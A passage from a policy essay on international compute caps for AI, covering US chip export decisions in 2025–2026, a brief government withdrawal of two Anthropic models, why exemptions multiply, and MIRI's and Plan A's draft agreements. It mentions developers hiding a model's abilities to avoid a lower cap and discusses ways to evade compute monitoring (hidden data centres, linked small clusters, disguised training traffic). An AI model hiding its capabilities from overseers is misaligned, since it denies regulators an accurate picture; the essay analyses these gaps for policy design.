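Lobbying alone does not explain the repeal either. The Biden administration heard much the same objections and published the rule anyway. The new administration was more receptive to the companies, and their arguments gave it a reason to act. It dropped the quotas on third countries, where American companies had most to sell, but kept the older controls on China, which also suggests that lobbying was not the only cause. A president who wanted chips to offer in negotiations would have disliked a fixed quota regardless of Nvidia's view. Lobbying probably affected the timing and scope of the repeal more than the president's general approach, though there is no way to test this.

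### The case for repeal

Some of the objections were right. The quota used the buyer's country as a proxy for trustworthiness, so a well-guarded data centre in Poland faced limits that a badly guarded one in Spain did not. The trusted-company programme could have reduced the risk of theft on its own, which was roughly Microsoft's position. The worldwide licence requirement also created paperwork for many sales that posed no threat.

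The bureau conceded much of the economic case. It wrote that the world could not get the full benefit of advanced AI unless trustworthy foreign organisations could obtain large numbers of chips, and that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead.

The argument about China was weaker in the short run because Chinese chip makers could not yet supply their own market, let alone 100 others. It is more convincing over a decade, because a capped country that doubts its supply has a reason to pay for an alternative. Capped labs and their governments would have the same reason, though a treaty that also limited Chinese chips would leave them with fewer alternative suppliers.

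### From the H20 to the H200

The US loosened its controls on China during 2025. In July the government decided to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, and in August, after negotiations, Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. On 8 December Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20 by the bureau's measure.

The bureau put this into effect on 13 January 2026. It began to review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, according to its release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Until then it had effectively presumed against approval. Sellers had to show that the exports would not reduce the supply for American customers, that the buyer screened its own users, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips. China could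 get no more than half as many chips as were sold in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

Within days, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports, against the wishes of the White House (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The approvals still went ahead. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had pressed his staff to speed them up.

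Licensing records that the committee released in November show that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the bureau approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and that AMD could sell another 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent.

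Far fewer chips arrived than the bureau had approved. The records, dated 11 May, list the sales as approved but not shipped, and deliveries picked up only after mid-July. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the third quarter, before it stopped shipping in November. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

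China's own import restrictions held shipments down for much of the year. American limits were not the main reason for the shortfall, since the bureau had approved far more than Nvidia shipped. An international lab could not count on similar restraint from governments whose labs it held back, because they would want those labs to use every exemption they got.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

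In June 2026 the government restricted an American developer much more severely, and backed down much faster. An executive order of 2 June had offered AI companies a voluntary review of new models and expressly ruled out mandatory licences, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains. Ten days later, a Commerce Department order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to withdraw both models until 1 July.

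Someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that other models on the market carried the same risks.

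About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for listed trusted partners and for foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, saying that appropriate safeguards were in place. That may be true, but it doesn't show why two weeks were enough. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* found that his letter left unanswered the larger questions about using export controls this way.

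The order was also on weak legal ground, and the same administration had made it harder to defend by rescinding the Diffusion Framework. Export rules normally work from a list of controlled items, and a Harvard Law Review essay points out that the framework would have supplied the entry for model weights. Without that entry, the Commerce Department had to use a letter to one company.

The costs were also immediate and easy to see. Anthropic was worth more than $900 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) describes the order as a threat to OpenAI, Google and Meta as well. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models and that the two sides were already in court, so friendship with the administration is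 a poor explanation for the reversal. If a company on such bad terms with the government could get its models back in 19 days, a favoured national lab might expect to do better.

### Why exemptions multiply

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake will organise, while a large group whose members each lose a little usually will not. Suppose an exemption would earn one company $1 billion and impose $3 billion of expected harm on 300 million people, or $10 each. If a $5 million campaign raises the chance of approval by ten percentage points, it is worth $100 million to the company, while stopping it is worth only $1 to each person harmed. The company has a strong reason to lobby and the others have little reason to oppose it, so the exemption may pass even though it does three times as much harm as good.

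This problem is worse for compute caps than for most rules, because the harm from loosening one is a small change in the probability of a disaster. A company can show officials its lost sales, and they have no comparable evidence of the accidents that a cap prevented.

Each exemption then helps the next applicant. Competitors ask for equal treatment, as when AMD's chips came under the same policy as Nvidia's. The exempted product also becomes the new standard for what is acceptable. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by comparing it with models already on sale, and the framework exempted closed models because open ones were already exempt. The administration allowed the H20 and, five months later, the H200. That sequence fits the theory, but two decisions by one president who likes making deals are weak evidence for it.

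AI companies spend heavily on politics, though little compared with what they stand to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million of federal lobbying in 2025. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million that year to support candidates who favour light regulation. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in one quarter of 2026 were worth 19 times that amount. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which instead backs candidates who want stronger AI rules. Both groups have focused more on domestic AI laws than on chip exports.

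Companies also lobby together. In summer 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google soon added their names, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. The letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. These serious arguments would apply equally to a capped lab that wanted permission to train a larger model for defence, so defence is a likely first exemption in a two-tier regime. Forkast reports that the government's voluntary review already leaves out open-weight models.

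### Limits that held

Nvidia had even more to gain from selling China its newer Blackwell chips, yet the ban on them was still in place in January 2026, after the H200 was approved. The House committee's bill would have written that ban into law for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). Members of Congress who build careers on toughness towards China are a small group with a lot at stake, so the many people who would each bear a little of the harm from these sales had someone to represent them. Allowing the H200 may also have reduced the pressure to allow Blackwell sales, at least for a while.

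A better test comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Rich countries had to stop most uses of the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, but farmers could apply for "critical use" exemptions. The American exemption fell from about 9,500 tonnes for 2005 to about 235 tonnes for 2016, and then ended for nearly all crops, although on Olson's reasoning these exemptions should have grown. Each exemption expired after a year or so, and applicants then had to show again that they had no workable alternative. A technical committee checked the claim, and the other countries had to agree. Companies that sold substitutes had a reason to challenge weak applications.

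The same treaty has a permanent exemption for fumigating traded goods against pests, and use under it stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for decades. Pests and trade make that use harder to replace, which may explain part of the difference, but the rules on expiry surely explain some of it too.

A carve-out from a compute cap could expire in the same way. But unlike methyl bromide, which is gone once a farmer has used it, a model trained under a one-year exemption would still exist when the exemption ended. The treaty would have to require the lab to delete the weights or hand them to the international lab. Member states could also put all carve-outs under one fixed total of compute. Each lab's exemption would then leave less for the others, giving them a reason to read its application closely.

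## Two draft agreements and their rules for changing the limits

Exemptions loosen a compute cap, and so do better methods if the cap stays unchanged. A two-tier regime therefore also needs rules for revising the cap. Two draft agreements work out such rules and how governments would enforce them, although neither is built around an exclusive lab. MIRI's November 2025 draft would put every developer in the world under the same cap. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026, would let American and Chinese companies advance together under a shared ceiling that rises over time.

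### MIRI's cap and its list of permitted methods

Article IV of MIRI's draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Before a developer starts a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, its government must send an inspection agency the training code and a compute estimate, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the run may start, but the agency can extend that deadline repeatedly. Inspectors can ask for copies of the model during training, and can pause a run or a whole class of runs if they see worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.

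MIRI explains that existing models would stay legal however much compute went into them, and that developers could post-train them up to the 10²³ limit. This limit is about 4,000 times the compute used in the *s1* distillation experiment. In a two-tier regime with this rule, capped labs would start with the best open-weight model released before the treaty. In late 2026, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public models. The international lab would have to move well beyond that level before the cap created much of a gap.

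MIRI's draft also restricts research into better algorithms. MIRI expects inspectors to enforce this by keeping a list of algorithms that existed before the agreement and flagging any monitored run that uses a newer one. If the list worked perfectly and training data did not improve either, A_cap would stop rising. Governments could then maintain an absolute ceiling without ever lowering the cap.

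The list would also help when staff move from the international lab to a capped lab. Inspectors would not need to find out whether the capped lab's new method came from a former employee of the international lab, because the capped lab could not use it either way.

However, inspectors would not see runs below 10²² FLOP. At least 23 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's earlier study took less compute than that, so researchers could break the rules by developing similar ones in small runs. MIRI admits it is betting that such research would not be enough to build superintelligence with 10²² FLOP.

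Labs could also get around the list by improving their data. MIRI says its agreement would limit improvements in data quality only "to some extent". Patel and Han found that newer data helped more than newer model designs, so a rule that froze only the designs might not stop most of the progress.

MIRI says that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so as a precaution it set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the compute used to train current frontier models. It assumed that the agreement would take one or two years to come into force, and acknowledged that a model trained at the cap would be more capable by then. If efficiency triples each year, a training run at the cap would by then be equivalent to one that used three to nine times as much compute when MIRI proposed the cap.

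Under the draft, a technical secretariat may modify the thresholds. Carve-outs from the cap need a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, the small group of governments that runs the agreement, and the agency's director-general must consider the activity safe. *Article IV* mentions self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, but the list is open-ended and the article allows carve-outs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Read literally, it would let the Council create an exclusive international lab by voting for a single carve-out, although MIRI aims to stop anyone from advancing towards superintelligence.

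### Chips that inspectors cannot see

MIRI would require monitoring for clusters of 16 H100s, partly because a cluster that small would need 730 days to reach the cap. That figure is about right for an expert developer and too short for most others. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them running constantly at that speed would take about 730 days. At 40% of that speed, which is more realistic, they would take five years. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, so they would take 730 days at half the rated speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also assumes that rate when it estimates training costs.

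On the same assumptions, 16 H100s pass the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in just over a week. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of this size.

A developer could also link several clusters that are each too small to need monitoring. Twenty-five clusters of 15 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month if linking them did not slow training. In practice it slows training a lot, because the chips have to exchange data over much slower connections. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of the size of a frontier run. If a frontier run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that is 5 × 10²³, half of MIRI's cap. Decentralised training therefore cannot yet exceed a limit set near the frontier, but it could soon exceed one as low as 10²⁴.

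Barnett suggests several responses. Governments could limit the total memory of unmonitored clusters, or require monitoring at a lower chip count, which would make inspection more intrusive. Internet providers could look for the data traffic that distributed training produces, though a skilled developer might disguise it. Intelligence agencies could also search for distributed training projects directly.

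Hidden data centres would be a larger problem. In a 2025 working paper for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers may have brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. If someone gathered 10,000 H100s at one hidden site, they could reach MIRI's cap in just over a day. Barnett adds that governments might stockpile chips before a treaty took effect and refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. He considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because very few factories can make them.

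In *The Closing Window*, Barnett also rates how hard it would be to reverse each of 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |
| Difficult to reverse | Untracked existing chips; untracked new chips; distributed training; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
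| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new AI paradigms and gains from longer inference; development of a dangerous model; release of a dangerous model; release of a model that can operate by itself |

Lowering the cap would not undo anything in the bottom row. Training normally leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If a capped lab built a dangerous model before governments lowered the cap, governments would have to monitor everyone who might run it. A carve-out that required a lab to delete its model at the end would also be hard to enforce, because the lab could keep a copy.

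### Plan A's shared and rising ceiling

Plan A is a year-by-year story in which the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the United States and China could make a deal without trusting each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones through sales records, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

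It also estimates that a covert project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Plan A is therefore meant to achieve its aims within about ten years. Treaties also tend to break down, and as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous training may come to need only equipment that inspectors cannot track. However, a capped lab with hidden chips could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within days, long before it could build anything like superintelligence.

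Ordinary devices might eventually become a problem too. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, far too many for any government to use in secret. If a frontier run is 500 times MIRI's cap, one device in 5,000 to 10,000 would be enough to reach the cap. Plan A would limit sales of consumer chips, or redesign them so they cannot train AI, if production were on track to roughly double.

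The permitted level of AI capability would rise in stages, according to *Executive summary* (2026) by the blogger hardlyworking1. All new training would stop at first and resume after long negotiations. From the early 2030s, both countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, they would pause at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people and use it to work on alignment before going further.

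Plan A would get most of its progress from larger training runs and deliberately slow down algorithmic progress. This gives governments more control, because they can count chips and destroy them if necessary, whereas they could not destroy knowledge of a better algorithm. China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country could easily seize the other's. If the deal ended, each side would be expected to destroy its own chips to stop the other from taking them.

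A two-tier cap does roughly the opposite. It stops the capped labs' training runs from growing but leaves the labs free to improve their methods. One commenter on Plan A's announcement favours a similar approach for everyone, with tight limits on chip supply while algorithms continue to advance. They think this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. But scarce chips would also slow research, which a cap on the size of individual runs would hardly do.

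The gap between companies under Plan A would be small. Alexander reports a forecast that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leading lab's compute. If training runs differed by the same factor of four and efficiency tripled each year, the smallest of these companies would trail the leader by about 15 months if everyone's compute stayed constant, or about nine months if everyone's compute doubled each year.

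### Total research transparency

Plan A would also require companies to publish nearly all their research. Anyone could read the training code and results that a lab's own researchers see and run the same kinds of experiments on its models. The weights would stay secret, and large companies could not release new open-weight models after 2030.

A METR employee argues for such openness in Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* (2026). When METR investigated the risk of losing control of AI at several companies, it had to justify each question in advance and could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. The companies could withhold parts of their answers from publication, and for months only a few METR staff could see everything METR had received. With full transparency, outsiders could find dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, and rival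 researchers could report a company that broke the rules.

The same post acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The author expects governments to settle for outside audits.

Critics of Plan A worry more about the discoveries. Under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that researchers who could publish freely might find an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI would run on modest hardware. The commenter wanted security clearances and criminal penalties for sharing advanced methods, as governments already have for some military technology. Another participant replied that if only Washington and Beijing knew such an algorithm, both could secretly use it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was open to tighter limits but thought restricting what researchers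 may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

Total transparency would push the efficiency ratio between an international lab and the capped labs towards 1. The international lab would lose the advantage of secret methods, which added about two years to the capped labs' lag in the earlier example. It would keep its advantage in compute and any gains from methods that work only at large scale. Rules against former staff sharing what they know would become largely unnecessary.

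Transparency could also make the cap more accurate. Regulators need to know how fast A_cap is rising to decide how far to lower C_cap, and they cannot measure methods that capped labs keep secret. A possible compromise is to make capped labs show their methods to inspectors, as MIRI's draft already requires for monitored runs, while the international lab publishes only its safety findings. But the METR employee's argument applies most strongly to the international lab, whose models would be the most dangerous and whose outside critics would have the least information.

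### Ways to revise the cap

Governments could lower the cap on a fixed schedule. Everyone would know the limits years in advance, and no cut would need a new vote. But the schedule depends on a forecast of efficiency growth. If it divides the cap by three every year and efficiency grows fivefold a year, the capped labs' effective compute is 13 times higher after five years. If efficiency only doubles each year, they lose 87% of their effective compute over the same period. Labs would also have a reason to start their largest legal training run just before each cut.

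An expert body, such as MIRI's technical secretariat, can adjust the cap as evidence comes in. It could measure progress by regularly training a small standard model with the best available methods, although this would miss methods that help only larger models. However, the evidence is open to dispute. Published estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from 3-fold to 60-fold, so a government that dislikes a proposed cut can cite a respectable study against it.

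Any procedure takes time. If it takes d years from measuring efficiency to enforcing the new cap, and efficiency grows g-fold a year, then the capped labs' effective compute rises in the meantime by a factor of:

g^d

An annual review whose decisions take six months to come into force can leave the cap 18 months out of date. Over 18 months, threefold yearly growth compounds to a factor of about 5, and tenfold growth to about 32. Governments that want to hold an absolute ceiling would have to set each new cap lower by that factor, which would make it stricter for everyone under it.

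A capability trigger would lower the cap when a legal model passes a test, for instance by automating a certain amount of AI research. This comes closest to measuring what people worry about. But a model has to exist before it can be tested, so the trigger must be set well below the dangerous level. Developers might also hide a model's abilities to avoid a lower cap. MIRI's rule that inspectors can pause a class of training runs has one advantage over this trigger, which is that it can work before training finishes.

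Governments could instead set the cap as a fraction of the international lab's largest run. If the fraction were one tenth, the compute ratio would automatically stay at ten. This rule suits the goal of keeping a relative gap, but the capped labs would pass any absolute ceiling sooner because their cap would rise with every larger run at the international lab. The rule would also fail to preserve the gap if the international lab stopped improving its models for safety reasons. Capped labs with the same methods would then match its best model in about two years if efficiency tripled each year, or in one year if it grew tenfold.

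A fractional cap also gives member governments an incentive to press the international lab to scale up before it is ready, because every increase in that lab's largest run would let their own labs train larger models.

A vote of member governments gives a cut to the limits the most legitimacy, but it is probably the slowest method and the easiest for opponents to block. The safest arrangement would probably be a schedule of cuts based on a high estimate of efficiency growth, with an expert body that could speed it up immediately.

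### Who could block a cut

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council in MIRI's draft agreement, and the Council could admit others later. Carve-outs need a two-thirds vote, so each country could veto them while the Council has only two members. With three members, any two could outvote the third, and with nine, it would take four to block a carve-out. The United States and China would therefore have a reason to keep the Council small or to insist on a permanent veto.

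Requiring a large majority works well for carve-outs, because the cap stays in place if members cannot agree, but it would work badly for cuts. If a two-tier regime required two-thirds of its members to agree to lower the cap, slightly more than a third could keep it unchanged while efficiency rose. Many members would be governments whose own labs a lower cap would hurt. The treaty could instead schedule cuts that take effect unless two-thirds vote to stop them.

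Plan A has no fixed voting rule. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents argue until both countries agree to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that governments would hesitate to give each other power over their economies without an agreed way to settle such disputes. One of Plan A's creators replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better procedure, and thought even case-by-case bargaining would improve on the current situation.

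The objection is stronger for a two-tier regime. Under Plan A, a ban applies equally to American and Chinese companies. In a two-tier regime, a lower cap would restrict only the capped labs and benefit the international lab. Before signing, the capped labs' governments would want a procedure for changing the cap that they could influence.

If members compromised on smaller cuts than they needed, they would still gain time. Suppose efficiency triples each year but members agree only to halve the cap each year. The capped labs' effective compute then grows by 50% a year instead of tripling. In the earlier example, the labs would match the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP frontier model after 15 years instead of 5.7.

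The agreement may not last that long. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), the AI Futures Project itself estimates a roughly 48% chance that Plan A would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If a two-tier treaty collapsed, capped labs could immediately apply years of improved methods to training runs hundreds of times larger. The jump in capability would be smaller if MIRI's list of permitted algorithms had held back research. Plan A's destruction of data centres would delay the jump, because the labs would first have to replace their chips.
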